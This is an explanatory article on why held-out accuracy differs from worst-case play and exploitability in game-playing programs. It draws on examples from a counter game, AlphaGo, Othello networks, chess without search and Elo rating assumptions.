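# Held-out accuracy and worst-case play in game-playing AI

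## The two measurements and what each one asks

Apart from match results, researchers have two main ways to judge how well a program plays chess, Go, Connect Four, poker and similar games. Held-out accuracy is the percentage of positions outside its training data in which the program's move or judgement is right. Worst-case play is the program's result against the best opponent there is. To measure it, researchers freeze the program and look for an opponent that beats it.

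A program that does very well on one measure often doesn't do well on the other. It can choose correctly in 99.9% of positions and still lose every game to an opponent who knows where it goes wrong. The reason is mostly arithmetic, and a game with eight counters is enough to show it.

### Positions, values and backward induction

The games discussed here have two players and are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. If a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the two players' scores always add up to zero. A *position* is the state of the game at one moment, including whose turn it is, and a *ply* is one move by one player. A *policy* is a rule that gives a move, or probabilities over moves, for every position. In chess and Go, both players see everything, and at least one optimal policy is deterministic. Players don't see everything in poker, where an optimal policy often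 has to randomise, as Schmid (2021) explains in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*.

In one simple game, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of eight, and whoever takes the last counter wins. There are only 34 ways the game can go. The rules treat both players alike, so the player about to move needs to know only how many counters are left, and there are just eight positions to decide about.

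*Backward induction* solves such a game from the end. With one or two counters left, the player to move takes them and wins. Three is a losing pile, because either move leaves the opponent one or two. Four and five are winning piles, because the player can cut the pile to three. Six is a losing pile, because either move leaves the opponent four or five. Seven and eight are winning piles, because the player can cut the pile to six.

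The result that this procedure assigns to a position is its *game value*, the outcome when both sides play perfectly from there. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, sets out the theory behind it. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that every finite game of this kind has a settled result: if neither player has a forced win, each of them can make sure of not losing. Write $v(s)$ for the value of position $s$ to the player about to move, and $T(s,a)$ for the position after move $a$. A policy $\pi$ gives nothing away at $s$ exactly when

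$$-v(T(s,\pi(s))) = v(s).$$

The minus sign is there because the turn has passed to the other side. A move that does not satisfy the equation is a *value-losing move*. For example, taking one counter from five turns a win into a loss.

### Held-out accuracy

Held-out accuracy is an average. Choose a distribution $D$ over positions, draw test positions from it that had no part in training, and count the share at which the program is right:

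$$\mathrm{Acc}_D(\pi) = \Pr_{s\sim D}\big[-v(T(s,\pi(s))) = v(s)\big].$$

This version needs an *oracle*, which is a solver or table that gives the exact value of a position. Chess has such tables for endings with few pieces, and *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) used the six-piece ones to find mistakes in recorded human games. Where no oracle exists, researchers use a strong human's move or the move chosen by a deep search, and "accuracy" then means agreement with that reference.

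The choice of $D$ matters a great deal. Human games are one common source of positions. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) tested Go networks on 915 games between strong amateurs from KGS, an online server. Self-play, where the program takes both sides, yields positions that the program tends to reach. Random legal moves yield positions that hardly anyone would reach on purpose.

The same kind of program can score very differently on positions from different sources. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained a Connect Four program on games against itself and checked its moves with a perfect solver. It matched the solver on 78.5% of moves over 60 self-play games, but on only 58.9% in positions from random play. The second figure is rough because it comes from only 56 positions. The solver also ranks fast wins above slow ones, so some of the moves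 counted as misses may still have kept the win. Even with these caveats, each percentage measures the program's accuracy only on the distribution of positions tested.

A related measure is the *generalisation gap*, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy when every answer is either right or wrong, as *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022) shows. Researchers use it to detect memorisation, since a program that has memorised its training positions does much better on them than on new ones. Strictly, the gap compares training accuracy with the true average accuracy over the whole distribution, which a test set only estimates. Confusing the two hides test noise and shifts in the distribution, according to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). A small gap is not evidence of a good program, because an untrained network also has a small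 gap and can have a very large error, according to *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022).

The gap between training and test accuracy is a poor guide to worst-case play because it compares two averages. A program that errs in one position in a thousand in both training and testing has a gap of zero, whichever positions those are and however easily an opponent can bring them about.

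The test may well miss the position. If a flaw turns up in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of draws, then $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For a one-in-a-thousand flaw and a thousand test positions, that probability is about 37%, and when the test misses the flaw, the measured accuracy is 100%. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that it takes at least $1/\varepsilon$ trials to be confident that a failure rate is below $\varepsilon$.

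The researchers also measured how much a deliberate search helps find failures, using a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. From random starting poses, the median agent fell about once in 110,000 trials. The researchers then trained a predictor on the falls of earlier, clumsier versions and used it to pick the poses. The median number of trials before a fall dropped to 33. Although the experiment has no opponent, choosing poses this way serves the same purpose.

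### Worst-case play

We now freeze the program and call it the *fixed player*. A *best response* is the opponent policy that does best against this player. On a small tree, we can find it by backward induction as before, except that on the fixed player's turns we follow the move its policy gives instead of the best move available. Only the opponent has choices left to make, so Schmid's algorithm solves the game in one pass from the ends of the tree to the root.

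*Exploitability* compares the outcome with what perfect play would have secured. Let $v_i^*$ be the game value for seat $i$ (moving first or moving second), and let $u_i(\pi,\sigma)$ be the result for the fixed player $\pi$ in that seat against an opponent $\sigma$. The shortfall in each seat, and the exploitability, are

$$\delta_i(\pi) = v_i^* - \min_{\sigma} u_i(\pi,\sigma), \qquad \text{exploitability}(\pi) = \frac{\delta_1(\pi)+\delta_2(\pi)}{2}.$$

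Exploitability subtracts the worst result from the game value so that a player isn't penalized for starting in a losing seat. In the eight-counter game, for example, the player who moves second loses to perfect play whatever they do. An exploitability of zero means that no opponent can do better against the fixed player than is possible against a perfect one.

Large games have too many decision points for a full pass through the game tree. Go has roughly $10^{170}$ (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020, *Approximate Exploitability*). Researchers instead search for a strong opponent or train one, and the amount that opponent wins is a lower bound on what a true best response would win.

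### One flaw, two scores

Give a program the correct move at every pile but one. With five counters left it takes one instead of two. Let the test set be the eight piles, each counted once. The program is right on seven of them, so its accuracy is 87.5%. (Three and six count as correct whatever it does there, because a losing pile has no value left to lose.)

When the program moves first, it starts from eight, a winning pile. It takes two and leaves six. The opponent takes one and leaves five. The program takes one and leaves four, then the opponent takes one, leaves three, and goes on to win. The program cannot avoid the pile of five, because its correct first move leaves six and the opponent can then take one. The worst-case result is therefore −1 in a game worth +1, so $\delta_1 = 2$. When the program moves second, it is in a losing position anyway, so $\delta_2 = 0$. Its exploitability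 is $(2+0)/2 = 1$, which is the highest this game allows and the same score as a program that chose wrongly wherever a wrong choice existed.

A program that plays five correctly but takes two from seven also has an accuracy of 87.5%. Moving first from eight, it takes two, and since the pile only shrinks, it never faces seven. Moving second, it could face seven only if the opponent blundered, and a best response doesn't blunder. Its exploitability is therefore zero. The two programs have the same accuracy, but when moving first, this one can't be beaten, while the other always loses to a best response.

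In a bigger game that starts with 1,001 counters and keeps the flaw at five, accuracy over all the piles rises to 1,000 out of 1,001, or 99.9%. Exploitability is still 1, because the program always leaves a multiple of three, so the opponent eventually faces six and can leave five. Yet against an opponent who removes one or two counters at random, the program loses only one game in eight if it moves first and takes one counter whenever it faces three. These cases differ in how much more often the bad position comes up in play against the opponent than in the test set. We call that factor the coverage ratio, and researchers call its largest value over all positions a concentrability coefficient.

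The two scores also have different units. Accuracy is a share of positions, while exploitability is measured in units of the game's result, so subtracting an exploitability of 1 from an accuracy of 99.9% is meaningless. When researchers speak of a gap between held-out accuracy and worst-case play, they mean that a program is right on nearly all held-out positions but can always be beaten.

Exploitability is a coarse measure in games that end in a win or a loss. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program that loses to one line of play gets the same score as a program that always resigns. They prefer to ask how much training an opponent needs before it finds a winning line, and they trained such an opponent to beat a strong Go program.

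Accuracy has a less obvious problem in games where positions can repeat, because a player can avoid every move that throws away a win and still fail to win. Garrido Merchán tested a chess network on the ending of king and queen against a lone king. A language model had written all the network's weights without training data, so every position was new to the network. It played checkmate in all 2,448 positions where mate in one was available. It never allowed an avoidable stalemate or left its queen to be taken in any of the 144,508 legal positions. Those mistakes are the only single moves that throw away the win, so its accuracy by the formula above is 100%. But against the most stubborn defence, it delivered mate in only 9.13% of 3,000 games. The rest reached the move limit, which was three times the length of the longest forced mate.

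A pile of counters only shrinks, so a player who never gives up a winning position must win, but a chess player can keep a winning position without getting any closer to mate. A stricter test of accuracy is whether each move brings mate closer, and the network's moves did so in only 39% of positions.

### How programs choose a move, and what "superhuman" covers

Many programs in this field follow the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Its core is a *policy-value network*, a neural network that takes in a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The network learns both from self-play. Used alone, it usually plays the move with the highest probability.

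*Tree search* looks ahead before choosing a move. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and favours moves with a high probability from the network, good results so far and few previous tries. AlphaZero then chooses its move based on how many times the search tried each one.

Schmid observes that with exact values, looking one ply ahead would already give perfect play. Search helps because the network's values are only approximate, and it can help a lot. Timbers and colleagues trained a chess network that, without search, could not beat the weakest setting of Stockfish, a standard chess engine. With search, it beat level 5. The same weights produce a different fixed player when search is added, so any claim about accuracy or exploitability has to include the search budget.

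Silver and colleagues called AlphaZero's play superhuman, largely because of its results against other programs, including 100 games against Stockfish without a loss. That claim describes how well AlphaZero played against the opponents it met. Kong and colleagues distinguish superhuman play from *perfect* play, which means choosing an optimal move in every legal position, as judged by an oracle.

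AlphaZero's Go results show the difference. It won its match against an earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, but lost 19 games with White and 21 with Black. Those games had no draws, so with perfect play one colour always wins, and a perfect player would never have lost with that colour. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* calls Go networks "very far" from perfect and points out that a perfect network would need no tree search.

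A player can also be unbeatable without playing perfectly in every position. *Othello is Solved* (2023) describes a script that never loses from the opening position. It looks up stored results while more than 36 squares are empty, then uses Edax, an Othello program, to play the rest perfectly. Game theorists call a game *weakly solved* when they have such a strategy from the starting position, and *strongly solved* when they have one from every legal position. A weak solution may make errors in positions that its own moves avoid, as the counter program that errs at seven does, but no opponent can exploit them. Chess has neither kind of solution, though most people who have studied the question believe that best play leads to a draw.

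## Held-out accuracy, ratings and playing strength

No oracle covers the whole of chess or Go, so researchers who build programs for these games rely on two easier measurements. They compare the program's choices with imperfect labels on held-out positions, and they turn its match results into a rating. The comparison with labels requires no games, and it works fairly well as a stand-in for playing strength among similar networks that learned from the same data, but it can fail completely for networks that learned in different ways.

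### Drawing and splitting the positions

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a chess network on 10 million games from Lichess, an online chess server. They tested it on held-out positions from 1,000 games played the following month. Before training and testing, they removed duplicate positions, so the starting position counted only once even though every game begins with it.

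When the researchers trained a small network on positions at their natural frequencies, without removing duplicates, its agreement with the reference moves fell from 63.0% to 48.2%. They suspect that the network learned less because this data repeated popular openings so often. Some of the drop may also come from a mismatch between the training data and the test set, which had no repeats.

Although the training and test games came from different months, 14.7% of the test positions also appeared in the training data, mostly from early in the game. Ruoss and colleagues left them in because removing them would have made the test less like real chess. Any test made only of new positions leaves out the openings that players reach most often.

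A worse kind of overlap comes from splitting the data by position instead of by game. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, used 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, about 184 per game. If we shuffled all the positions and held out a tenth, each test position would have about 165 positions from its own game in the training set, some differing from it by a single stone. If the label is the winner of the game, they all have the same label, so a network that has memorised the training games will appear able to judge new positions.

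The Go researchers instead held out the first million positions in their dataset. If the dataset lists games one after another, at most one game has positions on both sides of the split.

Liskowski, Jaśkowski and Krawiec (2017), in *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks*, added every rotation and reflection of each board to their data, then split the enlarged set by position and held out 5% for testing. If they drew that 5% at random, nearly every test position had a rotated or mirrored copy in the training set. The overlap probably did little harm, because their networks scored only about a percentage point better on the training positions than on the test positions, and both scores were far below what memorisation would have produced.

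### What counts as the right answer

The next choice is the label. Human moves are easy to get but noisy, because players choose different moves in the same position. Because of this disagreement, even a perfect predictor could match only 91.16% of the recorded moves in the Othello database, or 97.49% with duplicates removed.

An engine's move is more consistent, but its quality depends on the engine and its thinking time. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish 16 examine each legal move for a twentieth of a second. A game result also reflects every mistake the players made after the position. Only an oracle gives the game value itself.

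Matching the label is therefore different from avoiding value-losing moves. In the eight-counter game, every pile is labelled with a single move, even the piles of three and six, where both moves lose against perfect play. A perfect program that chooses the other move at both of these piles matches six of the eight labels, or 75%. A beatable program that errs only at five scores 87.5% if it matches every other label, so the test ranks it above the perfect program.

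We can say exactly what agreement does establish. Let $\ell(s)$ be the labelled move at position $s$, and let $e$ be the share of test positions where the labelled move itself loses value. Then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_D(\pi) \;\ge\; \Pr_{s\sim D}\big[\pi(s)=\ell(s)\big] - e,$$

because a program that matches a sound label has played a sound move. This sets a floor under the program's true accuracy. It doesn't set a useful ceiling, since the moves that miss the label may all be harmless or may all be blunders.

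Harmless misses are common. In the chess data, every move that forces checkmate gets the same label, a 100% chance of winning, whether mate is three moves away or five, so when several moves force mate, the choice of a "best" one is arbitrary. Go programs are known for "slack" moves, which give up points once the win is safe. A test that measures lost points counts these moves as errors, although they don't change the game value.

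Some researchers use the program's own search as the reference. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* compared the favourite moves of four networks with the moves they chose after a long search, over four complete games. The moves matched in 53% to 64% of positions. In three of the games, the fully trained networks' moves matched those from their searches at least as often as the half-trained networks' moves did, but in the fourth, an amateur game, they matched less often. The measure is weak as a test of safety because when a network misjudges a position and its search doesn't correct the mistake, the moves match and the position counts as a success.

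A network's value estimates are numbers, so they need a different scoring formula, usually mean squared error. This is the average squared difference between the estimate and the label, so lower is better.

### How AlphaGo's value network overfitted

The best-known failure on a held-out test in game-playing AI exposed a real problem. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in 2015, used a value network to estimate who would win from a given position. When Silver and colleagues first trained this network on complete human games, its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on the test positions.

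The network had memorised the results of particular games. Successive positions were nearly identical and all had the same result, so the network could predict the result by recognising the game, which didn't help with new games.

To fix this, the researchers generated more than 30 million self-play games and took one position from each. To vary the positions, they picked a random move number for each game, had a network trained on human games play up to that point, and then made one random legal move. A stronger network played both sides from there to the end. The training example was the position just after the random move, paired with the game's final result.

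On the self-play data, the error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing, so the gap between them shrank from 0.18 to 0.008. The fall in test error from 0.37 to 0.234 is harder to interpret, because the first figure comes from human games and the second from self-play.

The new labels also had a limit that more data would not remove, because they recorded who won when the stronger network played itself. If perfect play wins a position but that network usually goes wrong there, most labels for similar positions will be losses. The value network therefore learned to predict the stronger network's results, which are close to the game value only where that network plays well.

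### When the better predictor plays worse

AlphaGo also had a policy network, trained to predict the moves of strong KGS players. The best version predicted the move correctly in 57.0% of test positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group. Silver and colleagues tried networks with different numbers of filters (pattern detectors) in each layer. For the most accurate versions, they averaged the network's answers over rotated and reflected copies of the board. Each version played against the 192-filter network, both on its own and as part of AlphaGo's search.

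| Policy network | Test accuracy | Wins without search | Wins with search | Time per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 filters | 54.6% | 36% | 53% | 2.8 ms |
| 192 filters | 55.4% | 50% | 50% | 4.8 ms |
| 256 filters | 55.9% | 67% | 55% | 7.1 ms |
| 256 filters, 2 copies | 56.5% | 67% | 38% | 13.9 ms |
| 256 filters, 4 copies | 56.9% | 69% | 14% | 27.6 ms |
| 256 filters, 8 copies | 57.0% | 69% | 5% | 55.3 ms |

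Without search, small gains in accuracy brought large gains in strength. An increase from 55.4% to 55.9% was enough to win two games in three. With search, the most accurate version won only one game in twenty. It took more than eleven times as long as the 192-filter network to evaluate a position, so it could search far fewer positions.

Speed doesn't explain every reversal. The researchers improved the network trained on human moves by having it play earlier versions of itself. The improved network won more than 80% of games against the original, but AlphaGo played better when the original guided its search. The researchers guessed that this was because humans consider a wider range of promising moves, while the improved network had learned to concentrate on one.

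AlphaGo Zero gave a cleaner test of whether learning to predict good players' moves makes a program play well. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared this program, trained entirely on self-play, with a network of the same architecture trained to predict human moves. The human-trained network was better at predicting both professional players' moves and the winners of their games, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed it in playing strength within 24 hours of training.

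The labels, which are the moves professionals played, explain at least part of this. A program that finds a better move than the professional did gets no credit for it, so its accuracy can fall as it becomes stronger than the professionals. Silver and colleagues suggested that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy different in kind from human play.

They found a smaller reversal when they compared network designs trained on the same self-play games. Merging the policy and value networks into one made move prediction slightly less accurate, but it reduced the value error and added about 600 points to the program's Elo rating. (On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.) The merged network ran faster, but the researchers thought that making the two tasks share one representation mattered more. Card games have also produced a mismatch, in which lower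 error on held-out data did not lead to more wins.

### The Othello study

The best evidence that accuracy tracks strength comes from Othello. Liskowski and colleagues trained several networks to predict the moves of tournament players, with test accuracies from about 57% to 64%. The networks then played, without any search, against 13 programs from earlier research that looked one ply ahead and against Edax-1, the Othello program Edax limited to a one-ply search.

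Both sides played deterministically, so every game from the starting position would have been the same. The researchers therefore used 1,000 different openings and had each pair play every opening twice, swapping sides. The winning rate was the share of available points, with half a point for a draw.

Each extra percentage point of accuracy was associated with a winning rate 1.7 percentage points higher against the 13 older programs and 3.4 points higher against Edax-1. Most of the better networks already took more than 94% of the points from the older programs, so they had little left to gain against them.

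The relationship is looser than the paper claims. It reports that a straight line explains 99.7% of the variation in results against the 13 programs and 99.9% against Edax-1. But in its results, one network with 60.5% accuracy scored 80.7% against Edax-1, while another with 61.9% accuracy scored 79.0%. The fitted line predicts that the second would score almost five points higher than the first. With an error that large, the usual measure of fit can't be close to 99.9%.

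The line also seems to flatten at around 63% accuracy. Liskowski and colleagues combined ten networks into one predictor, which raised accuracy from 62.7% to 64.0%. The slope against Edax-1 implies that the winning rate should have risen by more than four points, but it only went from 87.5% to 87.6%. They point out that this might be an outlier. It is only one predictor, though the same thing happened against the 13 older programs, where the winning rate was close to 100% but still had room to rise.

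Edax is a much clearer exception. With a five-ply search, it matched the human moves in 59.7% of positions, three percentage points less than the best single network, but it took about 90% of the points against that network. Searching five plies instead of four raised Edax's share of the points from about 80% to 90% without changing how often it matched the human moves. Edax plays well but differently from the people in the database, so agreement with their moves is a poor measure of its strength.

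The researchers also tested when the network's mistakes hurt it most, by letting Edax-5 choose its moves for one quarter of the game at a time. This helped much more in the later stages, even though the network predicted moves about equally well at every stage except the opening. One reason may be that late errors in Othello do more damage, because one move can flip many pieces and there is little time to recover. Another may be that Edax plays best late in the game, when a five-ply search can often reach the end.

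### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues more recently tested how well a network can play chess by prediction alone. For each legal move, their 270-million-parameter network predicts Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. It plays the move with the highest prediction, without searching further ahead.

The network chose Stockfish's top move in 69.4% of the test positions. It also solved 93.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles (95.4% in the paper's second version), even though a puzzle counts as solved only if every move is correct, and most puzzles need several moves. Measured accuracy therefore depends a lot on the choice of positions and labels. Puzzles tend to have one clearly best move, while many ordinary positions have several that are about as good.

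Among networks of this kind, playing strength rose with accuracy. The version with 9 million parameters agreed with Stockfish 64.2% of the time and had a rating of 2007 in an internal tournament. The figures were 68.5% and 2224 for the version with 136 million parameters, and 69.4% and 2299 for the version with 270 million.

Accuracy tracked playing strength less closely when the networks were trained to predict different things. The researchers trained three small networks on a million games. The first learned to predict Stockfish's move, the second to estimate the chance of winning from a position, and the third to estimate that chance for each legal move. They agreed with Stockfish 56.7%, 58.5% and 63.0% of the time, respectively. When the same three kinds of network played each other, the second was rated 257 points above the first, and the third 235 points above the second. So an accuracy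 gain of 1.8 percentage points came with a slightly larger rating gain than one of 4.5 percentage points.

The likely reason is that the network trained only to name the best move played worse moves when it missed Stockfish's choice, since it was much worse at ranking the remaining moves. Accuracy counts near misses and blunders equally. When the researchers repeated the comparison with equal numbers of training examples, the two value-predicting networks were about level, and the move-naming network still trailed by about 250 points.

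The large network's rating also depended heavily on its opponents. It reached 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. If both ratings were on the same scale, a player rated 2895 would be expected to take about 97% of the points from one rated 2299. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations:

- Humans tend to resign lost positions, and programs play on. The network sometimes drifted when it was winning, because many moves looked equally good to it, so playing on gave opponents a chance to escape.
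- Humans and programs on Lichess rarely play each other, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.
- The network occasionally makes a tactical mistake, and programs may punish it more severely than humans do.

The paper doesn't show how much each of these contributes, but there is some direct evidence for the last one. Strong chess players who reviewed the games found that most losses to programs resulted from a single tactical blunder in the game. They also noticed that the network tended to choose moves that set difficult problems, even when those moves weren't objectively best. Such moves work well against people but poorly against an engine that calculates well.

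The network's 69.4% agreement with Stockfish can't show whether the other 30.6% of its moves include such a blunder, or how easily an opponent could provoke one.

The ratings also reflect a little help from Stockfish. When the network's five best moves all looked almost certain to win, the researchers checked them with Stockfish and, if its evaluation agreed, played the one it rated highest. They added some randomness to the first five moves of each game, partly to stop opponents from winning the same way repeatedly. After those moves the network was deterministic, and the researchers say they can't rule out that a persistent opponent would find a weakness. Neither rating measures that risk, because no opponent was systematically looking for weaknesses.

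The smallest network played worse when the starting position changed. Its rating against programs was 2054 in ordinary chess and 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game. The rules of movement are nearly the same, but the opening positions are unlike those the network learned from.

The strongest networks that play without search come from the team behind the program Leela Chess Zero. The team's paper *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) contrasts its goal of playing strength with the attempt by Ruoss and colleagues to copy a search-based engine. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that Leela's networks have higher ratings without search, and report that the team's newer networks outperform their own at a similar size and with less computation.

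Even when its training labels are perfect, an accurate network can fail to win. Garrido Merchán's 2026 network never gave up a won ending but rarely delivered mate. Because the ending was so small, this result doesn't show how often the problem occurs in stronger programs.

### What an Elo rating assumes

Ratings have a weakness of their own, which comes from the formula behind them. If players $A$ and $B$ have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the Elo model gives the probability that $A$ beats $B$ as

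$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

Under the Elo formula, equal ratings give each player a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. (The 2016 AlphaGo paper prints the formula with $e$ in place of 10, but its example, a 79% chance of winning for a lead of 230 points, only works with 10.) A computer program finds the ratings that best fit a set of results. Only the differences between ratings matter, so researchers fix the scale by giving one player a known rating, which for AlphaGo was Fan Hui's.

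The formula puts every player on a single line, and this has a strong consequence. If $A$ beats $B$ three times as often as it loses, and $B$ does the same against $C$, then $A$ must beat $C$ nine times as often as it loses. The odds always multiply, whatever the players' styles. Write $L_{AB}$ for the logarithm of the odds that $A$ beats $B$. The model requires

$$L_{AB} + L_{BC} + L_{CA} = 0$$

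for every three players.

Published Go results allow a rough check of the Elo formula. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and an earlier version, AlphaGo Master, was rated 4,858. The formula predicts that AlphaGo Zero should win 87% of games between them, and it won 89 out of 100. AlphaGo was rated 3,140 when it ran on many machines and 2,890 when it ran on one. The formula predicts that the many-machine version should win 81% of games between the two, and it won 77%.

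Ratings predicted results less well when AlphaGo gave its opponents a head start. With four free stones, the program Crazy Stone had a rating of 2,526, so single-machine AlphaGo should have won 89% of their games, but it won 77%. Against Zen, another Go program given the same head start, AlphaGo should have won 94% and won 86%. A single rating per player therefore didn't accurately describe how these programs did against each other.

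The model fails when players beat one another in a circle, as rock, paper and scissors do. Suppose $A$ beats $B$ in 75% of games, $B$ beats $C$ in 75%, and $C$ beats $A$ in 75%. Each player wins half its games overall, so the best-fitting ratings are all equal, and the model wrongly predicts 50% for every pairing. Collecting more games won't reduce this error, because it isn't due to chance.

It is possible to separate the part of the results that ratings can describe from the part they can't. For $n$ players, let $r_i$ be the average of $L_{ij}$ over all $j$, counting a player's odds against itself as even. Then we can write

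$$L_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + C_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j C_{ij} = 0.$$

The difference $r_i - r_j$ is an ordinary rating gap. The remainder $C_{ij}$ is how much better or worse player $i$ does against player $j$ than the ratings predict. In the circle of three players, all the ratings are zero, so the remainder accounts for all the results.

Cycles are a practical concern in self-play, because a program that only learns to beat its latest version could cycle through strategies without getting any better. During AlphaGo's training, the researchers picked opponents at random from a pool of earlier versions to keep the network from adapting too closely to one of them. AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly, without the oscillations its designers had expected based on earlier work. This is good evidence that it was making real progress against other versions of itself, but not that the final version had no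 weakness, since a rating doesn't show specific weaknesses.

Researchers have since found a real cycle in Go, where a program that beats strong humans loses to a trained adversary that amateurs can beat. Such an adversary has little effect on the program's rating. Suppose a program wins 90% of its games against each of 100 equally rated opponents, and one of them is replaced with an adversary that always wins, while the other 99 ratings stay fixed. The program's worst-case result becomes a certain loss, but its overall score falls only from 90% to 89.1%, which lowers its rating by about 17 points.

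## How rare errors become forced losses

Held-out accuracy is an average, like a rating, so it can be high even when one opponent reaches the same error in every game. The worst case depends on the test error rate, the length of the game, and the coverage ratio.

### From an error rate to a chance of losing

Let $B$ be the set of positions where a fixed, deterministic player makes a value-losing move, and let $e$ be the probability that a test position from $D$ is in $B$, which is one minus the accuracy defined earlier. The player makes at most $H$ moves in a game. Against a given opponent, let $d_t(s)$ be the probability that the player makes its $t$-th move at position $s$, and let $d(s)$ be the average of $d_t(s)$ over the $H$ moves. The coverage ratio at $s$ is $d(s)/D(s)$, and $C$ is its largest value over all positions and all opponents we want to guard against.

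The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. This is the *union bound*, and here it gives

$$\Pr[\text{at least one value-losing move}] \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{s\in B} d_t(s) \;=\; H\sum_{s\in B} d(s) \;\le\; H\,C\sum_{s\in B} D(s) \;=\; H\,C\,e.$$

The second inequality replaces the opponent's distribution with the test distribution, which introduces the factor $C$. We have to set $C$ to the largest ratio between the two distributions anywhere because we don't know where the errors are.

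A player that errs once in 10,000 test positions and makes 60 moves per game gives up the game value in at most 0.6% of games if its opponent produces the same mix of positions as the test ($C = 1$). With independent errors the figure would be $1-0.9999^{60}$, or 0.598%, so the bound is close to exact here. The bound rises to 60% at $C = 100$, and above about $C = 167$ it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

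In a game that must end, a player who never makes a value-losing move gets at least the game value, so $HCe$ also limits how often the player can finish below that value. This fails when positions can repeat, as with the chess network that kept its queen but rarely delivered mate. The bound can also overstate the losses, because the opponent must still exploit the error. In the 1,001-counter game, an opponent who moves at random leaves the flawed program a pile of five in half the games it starts, but wins only one in eight.

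Errors compound faster in tasks with a reward at every step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the usual reasoning. If a learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on each of $H$ moves, its first error comes at move $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If it never recovers, it loses the remaining $H-t+1$ rewards. For small $\varepsilon$, the expected loss is about $\varepsilon H^2/2$. A game of chess has only one reward, the final result, so the bound on its expected loss grows with $H$ rather than $H^2$.

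For a program that always plays the same move in the same position, the bound can give a guarantee against every opponent only when no opponent can reach an error, which makes the bound unnecessary. An opponent who also plays deterministically can follow the same line in every game, so each position on that line accounts for at least $1/H$ of the program's moves. Its coverage ratio is then at least $1/(H\,D(s))$. If the program errs there, $e$ is at least $D(s)$, so $H \times C \times e$ is at least 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

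Randomised play makes losses harder to force. If a program chooses with equal probability between two sound moves on each of its first five turns, any one sequence of choices has a 1 in 32 chance of occurring. To win every time, an opponent needs a line that beats the program after each of the 32 sequences.

### What a random test leaves out

Suppose the player errs throughout a small region of positions whose total probability under $D$ is one in a million. The chance that a test of 100,000 random positions includes any of them is

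$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

Raising that chance to 95% takes about three million positions. If an opponent steers into the region once per game, one in 60 of the player's moves falls there, giving a coverage ratio of about 16,700. That is a hundred times the ratio at which the bound in the last example stopped being informative.

Even if a held-out test included a position where an opponent can force an error, the score would hardly change. A player that errs once in 10,000 positions makes about ten errors in a test of 100,000, and an eleventh raises the measured error rate from 0.010% to 0.011%. The score also wouldn't show that an opponent can force that error.

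Even a perfect test score guarantees little against a determined opponent. If the player gets all 100,000 positions right, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.003%. With 60 moves per game, the bound no longer guarantees anything once the coverage ratio reaches roughly 550.

### Counting the positions an opponent can pose

An opponent facing a frozen player can search for its errors in advance by trying out moves and seeing how the player answers. Suppose the opponent has ten choices on each of four moves, and the player always gives the same reply in the same position. The opponent's first move can present the player with 10 different positions, the second 100, the third 1,000 and the fourth 10,000, for a total of 11,110. At an error rate of 1%, we should expect about 111 errors among them, and at 0.01% about 1.1.

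The player meets only four of these positions in each game, so at the lower error rate a random opponent meets an error about once in 2,500 games. If the errors are independent, an opponent who examines the whole game tree first has about a 67% chance of finding at least one.

A fifth move raises the count to 111,110 positions and the expected number of errors at the lower rate to about 11. The opponent can therefore offset a tenfold drop in the player's error rate by looking just one move further ahead.

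These figures depend on some generous assumptions, one of which is that all the positions are different. Suppose the ten choices are ten points on a board, the opponent puts a stone on a new point each time, and the player's stones end up in the same places whatever order the opponent chooses. The tree then has only 385 different positions, and the expected number of errors at the 1% rate falls to about four.

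The count also includes errors that may gain the opponent nothing overall. Some of the 11,110 positions arise only after the opponent blunders, and the player's error there may only cancel that blunder. In others, the player is already in a lost position, so an error cannot make the result worse.

The least realistic assumption is that errors are independent. A neural network computes all its answers with the same weights, so if it misreads a group of stones, it will probably misread the same group in a position that differs by one stone elsewhere on the board. Self-play adds to the problem because the player mostly practices the lines it chooses itself. Researchers have trained agents for the game of Chomp that play perfectly on their own lines but make mistakes on others.

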